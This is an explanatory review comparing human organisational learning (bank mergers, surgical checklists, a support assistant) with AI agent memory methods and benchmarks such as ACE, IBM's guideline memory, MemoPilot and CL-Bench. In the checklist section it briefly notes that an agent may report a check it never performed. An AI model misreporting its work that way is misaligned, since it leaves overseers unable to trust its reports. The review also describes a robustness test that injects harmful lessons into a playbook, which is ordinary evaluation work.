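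The contrast with the banks arises partly because success means different things in the two settings. A bank converting an acquired bank's computer systems wants to repeat its last good conversion, while a consulting team bidding against five rivals has to offer something the others don't. Stored procedures suit the first goal much better than the second, so an agent's playbook is likely to be more useful for closing accounts than for writing a winning pitch.

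### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items and takes a few minutes to complete. The operating team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has received antibiotics. Surgeons already know these steps, so any benefit comes from getting teams to follow them reliably.

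Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

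*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, using records of more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything like the halving in the first study.

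Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, so there were fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. The hospitals also adopted it in different ways. In the eight-city study, local leaders worked with the researchers to introduce the checklist to the staff, and everyone knew the results were being measured. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported almost perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick every box without the team stopping to talk. In an editorial published alongside the Ontario results, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used the checklist.

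The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit. Neither study had a control group of hospitals that carried on without a checklist, and deaths in the eight hospitals might have fallen anyway, or because staff knew they were being studied. The Ontario records don't include observations from operating rooms, so they can't show how much of the gap between the results came from poor use of the checklist and how much from an inflated first estimate. Both explanations imply that handing out a checklist achieves little by itself. A harness can guarantee that a procedure appears in an agent's context window, but the agent may still report a check that it hasn't carried out.

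### An AI assistant in customer support

In the studies of banks, consultants and surgeons, people had to find the written knowledge or remember to use it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a system that delivered it automatically. A large software company gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those handled by the company's best performers.

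The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet. Among 5,172 workers, access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers who had the assistant and two months of experience did as well as those with more than six months of experience and no assistant. The most skilled and experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

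This seems to have happened because the assistant passed on habits that the best workers had never had to write down in a manual, such as which question to ask first. After the company introduced it, lower-skilled workers' chat messages became more like those of higher-skilled workers. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which individual workers seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the system to learn from. A similar result would follow from Zollo and Winter's argument about infrequent tasks.

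When the assistant failed and workers had to manage without suggestions, those who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they received it. The improvement was greater among those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had learned from the suggestions, since merely copying replies would not have kept them faster during an outage.

By contrast, an agent with a fixed model would return to its starting level as soon as it lost access to its playbook, no matter how many sessions it had spent reading the playbook. Such an outage is the same as the stateless condition of a controlled test.

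### When a written lesson helps

A lesson has to fit the new task, and people who have succeeded with it are tempted to assume that it does. In Zollo's dissertation, what a bank had done three acquisitions earlier predicted whether it would fully integrate a new one better than anything else, including the characteristics of the deal. *Learning of Inertia* (2017) also studied American bank mergers and linked this kind of repetition to poor results. Written rules can make this worse. *Manifestations of Higher-Order Routines* argues that codified experience makes it harder to adapt to a particular acquisition, and that successful buyers need separate practices to stop people applying a procedure where it doesn't belong. Singh told Wharton Magazine, in *Making Mega Mergers Work*, that a bank has to decide how much of its knowledge still applies and "how much is a useless legacy from the past".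 If an agent records the circumstances in which a procedure worked, the next session has some basis for that decision.

The quality of the feedback determines whether there is a lesson worth recording. The support company could see whether a conversation had solved the customer's problem, and it had many conversations to learn from. A bank that judges a merger by its profits three years later has one number, which also reflects interest rates, competitors and everything else the bank did in the meantime. Writing a post-mortem forces people to look for causes, but it doesn't give them more evidence. If they write down a guess as a rule, the next reader can't tell it from a rule that someone has tested.

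Good procedures need continuing work. One experienced bank in Zollo's fieldwork kept adding to its tools throughout the three-year study, moving from converting computer systems to tracking what happened to the acquired staff and then to measuring the effect on customers. An assistant trained on the best workers' chats also needs updating, but if those workers start following its suggestions, they may stop producing the better answers that a later version could learn from. A team of agents that all follow one playbook could run short of new lessons in the same way, unless some are free to try something else.

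The value of a written procedure also depends on the reader. In *Knowledge Gathering, Team Capabilities, and Project Performance in Challenging Work Environments*, Haas (2006) found that gathering more knowledge helped teams working in favourable conditions and hurt those whose conditions limited their ability to use it. Skilled readers have less to gain, as both the consultants and the support staff showed. General advice that a model already follows only takes up room in an agent's context window, while a fact about one client's software may save an hour. If developers switch to a stronger model, it may no longer need many of the procedures its predecessor wrote, but it will still need a record of where a particular company keeps its files.

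## How agents write and reuse notes, playbooks and skills

The model that writes an agent's playbook is usually the same one that reads it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways for a model to record what it learned on one task and retrieve it on the next. Most of the evidence comes from the methods' designers, who compare agents using their own method with agents that have no memory or use an older method.

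### From retries to shared memory

Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues (2023), has the agent write a short comment on what went wrong in a failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. The comment helps with retries but may be of little use for other tasks.

Voyager, by Wang and colleagues (2023), is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game of exploration and building. A language model writes short programs for jobs such as making a pickaxe, and the agent saves the programs that work. For a new job, it looks up saved programs with similar descriptions and can build on them by calling them from a new program.

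*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) applies shared memory to a stream of separate problems. In its basic form, the agent keeps one document of strategies and code snippets, reads all of it before each problem, and rewrites it afterwards. The method doesn't need the correct answers, because the model itself selects what to keep.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) stores many short items instead of one document. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and advice. After every task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent draws lessons from both successes and failures. Before the next task, the agent searches for items that came from similar tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini-2.5-flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

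Lessons from failures accounted for part of the gain. The Gemini agent solved 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%.

They also let the agent make five attempts at each task and write its lessons by comparing them. When only the best of the five attempts counted, success on the shopping tasks rose from 49.7% to 55.1% with memory, but only from 39.0% to 42.2% without it. The lessons improved too, since an attempt picked at random now succeeded 53.0% of the time. Memory and extra attempts therefore reinforced each other, which is a small step towards compounding. But the agent needed five times as many attempts, and the experiment did not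 test whether lessons from early tasks made later tasks easier to learn from.

Wu and colleagues point out that comparing attempts works only if at least one succeeds. Their system, which gets correct solutions from stronger models, gained 14.6 points on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. That gain reflects knowledge from the stronger models as well as learning from experience.

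### How ACE builds a playbook

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a playbook method called ACE, which divides the work into three roles. The main experiments use the same model for all three.

The first role, the Generator, attempts the task with the playbook in its context window and marks which entries were helpful and which were misleading. The Reflector then reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, such as an error message or the correct answer, and extracts lessons, which it can revise up to five times. Next, the Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries without changing the rest of the playbook. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and two counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm.

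Ordinary program code merges the new entries without a language model. It appends them, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

Suppose the accounting agent's playbook contains the entry "Request one month at a time from the bank export", with a helpful count of four. In June the agent uses this entry again and discovers that foreign payments appear under the wrong date. The Curator writes one new entry about the dates. The code appends it, raises the old entry's count to five, and leaves every other entry unchanged.

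Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, such as email, payments and music, in which an agent completes tasks by writing Python code. AppWorld reports the share of tasks that pass every check and, as a stricter score, the share of scenarios in which the agent completes every variant. DeepSeek-V3.1's average across both scores and two test sets rose from 42.4% without a playbook to 59.4% with one. GEPA, a method that searches for a better prompt, reached 46.4%. ACE still reached 57.2% when the Reflector did not have the correct answers, because the Reflector could learn from the code's error messages.

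ACE built the playbook by working through the same training tasks up to five times, but the gain levelled off quickly. The first pass produced 14.4 of the 17 points gained, bringing the score to 56.8%, and the repeats added only 2.6.

Feedback mattered much more on a task called FiNER, in which the model labels terms in financial documents and no error message shows that a label is wrong. When ACE learned from these documents one at a time without the correct labels, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the correct labels, it rose to 76.7%. Occasional harmful lessons did little damage in a separate FiNER experiment. When Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to write a harmful lesson at one step in five, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without harmful lessons. Accuracy fell below that of the model alone only when the Reflector wrote harmful lessons at every step.

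ACE's released code does not keep the playbook as tidy as the published method does. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which used ACE as a baseline, reports that the code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively, so it had to cap the playbook at 100 entries to keep it from becoming too long.

### Why rewriting a playbook loses detail

Rewriting a whole playbook can lose details, just as compaction can. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail remains after n rewrites is 0.99ⁿ, which is 55% after 60 rewrites and 13% after 200. With itemised edits, a detail is at risk only when the agent edits the entry that contains it.

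The loss can also be sudden. When Zhang and colleagues ran *Dynamic Cheatsheet* on AppWorld, its document grew to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy at that point was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

That was a single case, but a comparison within ACE supports the same explanation. On the easier AppWorld test set, task completion rose from 63.7% to 67.3% when ACE rewrote the whole playbook each time, and to 76.2% when it edited individual items instead. Both versions produced lessons in the same way, so most of the gain depended on keeping those lessons intact.

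A drawback of itemised playbooks is their length. ACE more than doubled the text the model had to read per AppWorld task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the added cost, but irrelevant entries are just as distracting.

### Stored programs and abstract concepts

A playbook entry is advice that the model has to interpret every time. A stored program, as in Voyager, does the same thing on every run, and the model doesn't have to work out the steps again. But the program can break when the software it controls changes, possibly in the middle of a job.

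In *Memento-Skills*, each skill combines instructions with runnable code. For each task, a search component called the router picks a skill, or the agent writes a new one if nothing fits. The agent then carries out the skill, and a judge marks the result. After a failure, the model identifies the skill most likely to have caused it and rewrites that skill's files. If a skill keeps failing, the system tries a fundamentally different approach or creates a new skill. A change takes effect only if the altered skill passes an automatically generated test.

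Choosing the right skill is difficult because two skills can share most of their vocabulary but do different things. The researchers trained the router to predict whether a skill would work for a request. It ranked the right skill first for 60% of 140 test requests, compared with 54% for an ordinary search by meaning and 32% for keyword search. But better routing barely affected complete runs, which succeeded 80% of the time with the trained router and 79% with the search by meaning.

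The system learned from 100 questions in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools, and then answered 65 new ones. It got 66.0% right, compared with 52.3% for a version that could retrieve skills but not improve them, a difference of about nine questions. The researchers also found that most of the skills the system had improved in training never came up in the test, because the questions were too different. The gain must come from a few widely useful skills or from some other part of the full system.

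Skills transferred better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions grouped by subject. Starting with five basic skills, the system built a library of 235 and scored 38.7% on new questions, compared with 17.9% for the cut-down version. A skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. Neither comparison included an agent without memory, so these figures measure the value of improving skills, not the full value of having them.

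Any growing library needs a way to tell which entries are useful. ACE relies on the model's own opinion of what helped, and Memento-Skills on how often a skill succeeds. A success rate can mislead, because a useless note looks good if it is used only on easy tasks. Wu and colleagues avoid this by attempting a task both with and without the retrieved notes and crediting the notes with the difference:

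r = S(with notes) − S(without notes)

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Notes retrieved for an easy task that the model solves either way earn nothing. This is the stateful-minus-stateless comparison applied to a single task, and it costs an extra attempt each time.

*ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory whose entries are meant to apply to more than one kind of problem. The paper uses ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. One rule might be to count objects, draw a column for each count and sort the columns. ArcMemo stores counting, drawing and sorting as separate concepts, because a record of the whole solution would help only if the same combination came up again. Each concept has blanks to fill in, such as what to sort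 by. A model then selects the concepts that seem relevant to a new puzzle.

On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 55.2% without memory, 57.7% with a version of *Dynamic Cheatsheet* and 59.3% with ArcMemo. ArcMemo's gain depended on selecting which of its concepts to give the model, since the score fell back to 55.2% when the model received all of them at once. In this main comparison, the concepts came from 160 human-written solutions, and the memory did not change during the test. The result supports using abstract notes but is not evidence that the agent learned from its own work.

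In a separate experiment, Ho and colleagues let a simpler version of ArcMemo update its memory during the test. This made no clear difference on the first try (56.0% with updates, 56.7% without). After two retries per puzzle, the version with updates scored 70.0% and the one without scored 67.7%. That fits the idea that newly solved puzzles help with others, but the gap is about as large as the variation between runs.

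### IBM's study of how much to remember

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's experience building a memory system and putting it into products. The team tested the system on AppWorld with models that completed from 40% to 92% of the tasks without help.

The agent first works through AppWorld's training and development tasks. After each one, the model writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently, and AppWorld's checks determine whether the attempt succeeded. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 attempts, 228 of them from successes. The system then groups similar lessons and merges two only if following one amounts to following the other. This left 191 guidelines, each with a count of the lessons it came from, and 144 of them came from a single lesson.

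The agent can receive all the guidelines or a selection. One selection method combines core guidelines, each drawn from at least three lessons, with others from tasks similar to the current one. In every case, the same model did the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, so no stronger model supplied the knowledge.

With all 191 guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rose from 79.8% to 89.3%, and its scenario completion rose from 64.3% to 80.4%. Task completion also rose on AppWorld's harder test set, from 60.4% to 72.9%. The table gives task completion for six models on the standard test set.

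| Model | No memory | All its guidelines | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% (all 207) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not run | 94.6% (a compressed set of 12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% (all 72) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% (all 191) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 64.6% (all 87) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 55.4% (about 29 per task) |

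Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Across identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between pass and fail, although the totals barely moved. Jayaram and colleagues therefore treat any difference of less than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b clearly improved, GPT-5.5's gain is borderline, and GLM-5 and Gemma-4-31B did not benefit.

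The two models that gained most needed different amounts of memory. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose with each increase, from 79.8% with no guidelines to 82.7% with 12, 83.9% with 19, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. The set of 12, IBM's first attempt at consolidation, was the kind of tidy list a person might ask for, but it left out lessons that had come up only once. In contrast, gpt-oss-120b solved about seven more tasks with about 29 guidelines chosen for each task than with its full set of 199. For this reason, Jayaram and colleagues call the right amount of memory a property of the model. A strong model can pick out the one relevant rule from 200, which a weaker model struggles to do.

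This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully rule out others. Each model read guidelines it had written itself, so gpt-oss-120b may have had worse guidelines as well as more trouble reading them. Giving it DeepSeek's guidelines would separate these two effects. The 29 guidelines were also chosen to suit the task, so they differed from the full set in relevance as well as number. When gpt-oss-120b received a fixed core of 24, it scored 53.6%, solving only four more tasks than with all 199.

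DeepSeek's results also show diminishing returns. The first 12 guidelines added about 0.24 points each, while the 144 that came from single lessons added about 0.025 each, or 3.6 points in total. At that rate, an agent would need about 40 more guidelines for each further point.

Guidelines helped most on tasks that a model could almost do already. On tasks of medium difficulty, DeepSeek's scenario completion rose from 62.5% to 93.8%. On the hardest tasks, gpt-oss-120b's rose only from 4.8% to 9.5%.

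A guideline supported by many lessons can still be wrong. One such guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was five, so it took the first page for the last and missed the rest. It then failed a task it had passed without memory. The researchers had to reword the guideline by hand because the system could not detect when a well-supported guideline was causing harm. They advise against running such a memory unattended without some check on whether its contents are correct or up to date.

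The first test in CUGA, IBM's assistant, found no significant effect on 50 tasks, but a bug had kept the agent from saving anything. After the fix, the gains with GPT-4.1 were too small to distinguish from noise, but GLM-5.3-Flash improved from 87.8% to 93.2% on AppWorld with 164 guidelines. In Orchestrate, another IBM product, an agent submitted an expense claim twice because of an unsupported image format. Later, given a different employee's receipt, it converted the receipt first and submitted it only once. This is a single example, but it shows an agent applying a lesson to a new case in a working product.

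### Training a model to write the notes

All of these methods use a prompt to describe a good note to a model that wasn't trained to keep notes. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) train the model that writes the notes. Their system, MemoPilot, has a player model and a writer model. Between games, the writer uses the record of the latest game and its own previous advice to write up to 512 tokens of new advice for the player. Training changes only the writer's weights. After training, both models are fixed and only the advice changes from game to game.

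Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they lead to high scores. Several copies of the system play the same opponent in parallel, and the credit for each writer's advice is the next game's score minus the group's average. If four pieces of advice lead to scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 2, and their credits are +2, 0, −1 and −1. Training then makes advice like the first more likely and advice like the last two less likely.

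The games were rock-paper-scissors, in matches of six rounds, and a simple form of poker. Each opponent followed a hidden strategy that the player could learn to exploit, and the test used strategies that had not appeared in training. The scores below are averages over five games, measured in rounds won minus rounds lost for rock-paper-scissors and in chips won or lost for poker.

| Source of advice | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
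|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Reflexion | 0.61 | −1.27 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.81 | −1.14 |
| Same writer, untrained | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The advice helped because the writer had been trained. Without training, the same writer's advice led to worse results at rock-paper-scissors than no advice. The trained writer's advice also helped a much larger player model, which scored 3.27 and 1.31. When the researchers instead gave the player a true description of its opponent's strategy, it scored only 0.75 at rock-paper-scissors because it could not turn the description into good moves.

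In another experiment, which bears more directly on compounding, the agent played five games against one opponent and then five against a different one, keeping its memory throughout. The earlier experience raised its average against the second opponent from 2.03 to 3.26 in poker, but lowered it from 3.28 to 2.56 in rock-paper-scissors. Learning about one opponent can therefore help or hurt an agent against the next, even when the game and the writer of the memory stay the same.

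When Cai and colleagues trained the note writer by crediting each note for all the games that followed, the poker score was only 0.61, because luck in the later games obscured the note's effect. Crediting only the next game solved that problem, but the writer then never learned to take notes for the long term.

MemoPilot was also tested outside games on StreamBench, a benchmark of continuous improvement, using 32 sequences of five related tasks. It raised accuracy from 69.5% to 73.5% on database questions and from 50.0% to 56.3% on programming problems, while an untrained writer lowered both. MemoPilot's gains here are much smaller than those in the games, and with so few tasks they amount to only a handful of extra correct answers.

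### What designers' own tests can show

Designers can test fairly reliably which parts of a method matter by removing one part and keeping everything else the same. The evidence for ACE's itemised edits comes from such a test. Comparisons between rival methods are less reliable, because designers know how to get the best out of their own method and often have to adapt the others to a task they weren't designed for, as Cai and colleagues did with Reflexion and ReasoningBank.

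Even in a careful comparison, final scores can mislead about how much memory helps. When Jayaram and colleagues at IBM ran ACE with DeepSeek-V3.2, it completed 80.4% of tasks, against 89.3% for their own system. But ACE's version of the agent used different instructions and examples, and without memory it completed 72.0%, against 79.8% for IBM's. Memory therefore added 8.4 points for ACE and 9.5 for IBM's system, a difference of about two tasks, though IBM's system used less than half as many tokens. Even when tested by a competitor, ACE produced a substantial gain, although a smaller one than the 12.5 points that Zhang and colleagues reported on the same tasks with an earlier DeepSeek model. CL-Bench, which has also scored ACE, is independent of the designers of the systems it compares.

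Few of these studies repeat their runs often enough to measure small gains. Ho and colleagues ran each setting three times, and their agent without memory varied by about three points, which is not much less than ArcMemo's gain of four. They also looked at the puzzles that only one system had solved and checked whether its memory held a relevant entry. For *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, they found no relevant note for three of its five extra solutions, so the agent may have solved those by luck. For a version of ArcMemo that read its whole memory, they found a matching concept for all five extra solutions. Few studies make such checks or test the same tasks in a different order.

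The practice tasks also tend to resemble the test. AppWorld's standard test set uses the same apps as the training tasks, so a rule about paging through results is likely to be useful again. Each task in the harder test set needs at least one app that did not appear in training, so gains there are better evidence of transfer. ACE could go through its training tasks five times, and Memento-Skills could retry a question up to three times, but an agent at work usually does each job once and can't retry it after the first attempt is graded.

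Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld with an agent that started with an empty playbook, was given each test task once and never saw the correct answers. It scored 56.1% on average, compared with 42.4% without memory. This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful things on the job, but we can't tell from an average over the whole sequence whether the agent was still improving by the last task.

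## Tests that run the same system with and without memory

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the tasks may be getting easier. Harder tasks can also hide real learning. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave models a sequence in which the same kinds of puzzle returned with new content. Even models without memory did worse on the returning puzzles than on the first puzzle of each kind. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, running without memory, used 16 percentage points more of its allowance of hints and wrong answers on the returning puzzles. Forgetting can't explain this result in a model without memory, so the returning puzzles must have been harder.

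High scores alone are not good evidence that an agent is learning, since a strong model may do well from the first task. To isolate learning, researchers compare runs of the same system with and without memory.

### Gain and normalised gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this for six kinds of work. The benchmark, known as CL-Bench, came out in June 2026 from researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI. Each of its tasks is a sequence of related problems, and the gain on problem t is

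gₜ = Aₜ − Bₜ

where A is the stateful score and B the stateless one. A hard problem lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

The six tasks have different scoring scales, and a system that already scores well has less room to improve. CL-Bench therefore also reports a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (A − B) / (M − B)

Here A and B are averages over the whole task, and M is the highest possible score. The denominator is the most the system could have improved, so the result is the share of that improvement it achieved. For example, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it on a task with a maximum score of 1. It gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or 43.6%.

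### The database task

That example comes from a task in which an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer earns

r = 1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer earns nothing.

Asawa and colleagues deliberately made the database awkward to query. It has ten tables with abbreviated column names, and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One task is to count the verified purchases in the electronics section. An agent that already knows that "g2" stands for electronics and "vrf" for verified needs only one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to rediscover both facts might need three queries and score 0.80.

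After question 20 the database changes, and the agent has to notice this for itself. Electronics get a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays. Dates for musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear. An agent that keeps using the old price column gets outdated prices and no error message.

The task illustrates the three criteria every CL-Bench task must meet. First, a system must start well below the maximum score because general training can't supply what it needs to know, such as what "g2" means in this database. Second, the problems must share a hidden structure, so that a fact learned on question 3 is useful on question 30. A series of unrelated problems from an existing benchmark would fail this criterion. Third, earlier problems must produce evidence about the shared structure, such as query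 results and error messages. Two or three specialists in each field also checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

### What CL-Bench found

The simplest system keeps the full conversation history in the context window. Another gives the model a notepad that it rewrites as it works. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains an itemised playbook. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one conversation going for a whole task and compact it when it gets too long.

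The table below shows each system's normalised gain, which is its total gain divided by its headroom, in per cent. The last row shows the cost of one pass through all six tasks.

| Task | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71 | 65 | 75 | 42 | 13 |
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 35 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
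| Database questions | 25 | 44 | 11 | 36 | 7 |
| Software fixes | 23 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 18 |
| Disease studies | 7 | −13 | 16 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | 7 | −25 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 23.9 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Cost | $30.40 | $38.60 | $31.50 | $18.30 | $62.80 |

Full history with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 12 systems tested, while ACE cost the most and ranked tenth. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats systems built to manage memory. That is clearly true of ACE, but less clear for the others. With GPT-5.4, full history gained 20.1%, and Mem0 had almost exactly the same gain and cost. Claude Code's average is also within the margin of error of the highest.

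The two leading systems don't strictly have persistent memory, because each works through a task in one long session. This is practical for a sequence of 12 to 120 problems, but an agent that works for a year can't keep every conversation in its context window. The notepad, Mem0 and ACE are closer to what such an agent would need.

ACE's results depended heavily on the kind of knowledge a task required. In radio monitoring, the agent has to keep a list of channels from a series of scans, including channels that are currently silent. ACE gained nothing there, perhaps because its playbook is meant for strategies and the task calls for an up-to-date inventory. On software fixes, ACE had the highest total score of any system, 11.6 out of 19, but it scored 10.0 without memory. Mem0 scored slightly lower but gained almost twice as much from memory.

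Three tasks produced little learning overall. Memory lowered the scores of seven of the 12 systems in the disease studies, five in poker and four in software fixes. The disease task asks for survival estimates for 36 groups of patients, using a series of studies that each measure different things. By the fifteenth study, one agent had seen relevant evidence on many of the groups, but it dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to another study and gave them all the same estimate. This task meets the third criterion only loosely, because it gives the agent no scores along the way and the agent has to notice for itself that its picture of the disease is inconsistent.

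In the poker test, the opponent changes several times without warning. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of two forced bets) without memory but only 115 with the notepad. Notes about one opponent may have misled it against the next, as happened in the rock-paper-scissors experiment with MemoPilot.

The published error margins understate the uncertainty in the smaller gains. Asawa and colleagues ran most stateful systems five times but each stateless baseline only once, and the margins reflect only the variation between stateful runs. GPT-5.4's poker winnings without memory ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds, depending on the software around it and on chance. A gain of 20 big blinds could easily come from an unlucky baseline run.

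A low score without memory can also make a system look like a good learner. In the disease studies, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of all 12 systems but the largest gain, because it had done even worse without its notes.

Sonnet 4.6's learning curve with full history differs from task to task. In sales forecasting, scores rise by the third forecast and then stay level. In radio monitoring, scores rise gradually as the agent adds channels to its map, but there are only 13 channels to find. On the database task, much of the gain comes from avoiding failures, since the stateless agent often scores zero on a question. None of these curves shows an agent learning faster because of what it has already learned.

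### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

CL-Bench splits normalised gain into two parts, using the points at which a task changes, such as the database migration:

normalised gain = f₁G₁ / (M − B) + f₂G₂ / (M − B)

G₁ is the average gain on the first problem of each stage, when the agent can rely only on what it knew before the change, and f₁ is the fraction of problems that come first in a stage. G₂ and f₂ are the same quantities for all the other problems. Asawa and colleagues call the first part stability and the second plasticity.

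The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability but adapted less well within each stage. Full history and Claude Code adapted best within each stage. Both ACE and the full-history setup with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so they gained mainly from repeated practice within a stage and did worse when the stage changed.

An agent can also overreact to new information. In one sales run, the agent gave one recent result more weight than several years of sales data. It decided that its last forecast for king-size beds in New York had been too high and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided that this had been too low and predicted growth of 16% a year, up to 580.

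Stability in this sense is narrower than long-term retention. On the database task, the first problems of the two stages are questions 1 and 21. The agent has nothing to remember at question 1, so stability depends only on question 21 out of 40. If the agent uses a fact from question 3 to answer question 35, the benefit counts as plasticity, although most people would call it remembering.

### Anthropic's run of the database task

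In November 2026, Anthropic published its own run of the database task with newer models. Each question began in a new session, and the agent could carry over only a folder of memory files. After answering, it was given the correct answer and could write a note for later questions. This is persistent memory in the strict sense, and many agents work this way in practice.

The average scores in the first three rows come from the Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*. The last two rows are CL-Bench's June results on the same task.

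| System | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, memory folder | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |
| Sonnet 5.5, memory folder | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Opus 5, memory folder | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 59% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 0.205 | 0.551 | 0.346 | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 0.183 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 11% |

Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it. If every answer was correct, it used about 2.4 queries per question with memory and about 5.2 without. Fewer queries and some wrong answers could produce the same scores.

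Successive models' notes help explain the improvement. An agent that gets a question wrong can record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess against the database and turn the result into a rule. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing the cause and left scattered files of untested ideas. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections when it was wrong.

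Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle. Most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls. A guess might read "electronics prices may be in cents", while a checked rule would read "electronics prices are in cents; divide by 100; confirmed on question 6". In the next session, the agent can use the checked rule immediately, but it has to run queries to check the guess or risk a wrong answer.

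Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its files first and to verify its guesses, its score nearly doubled. Instructions could therefore correct much of its poor use of memory without any change to the model.

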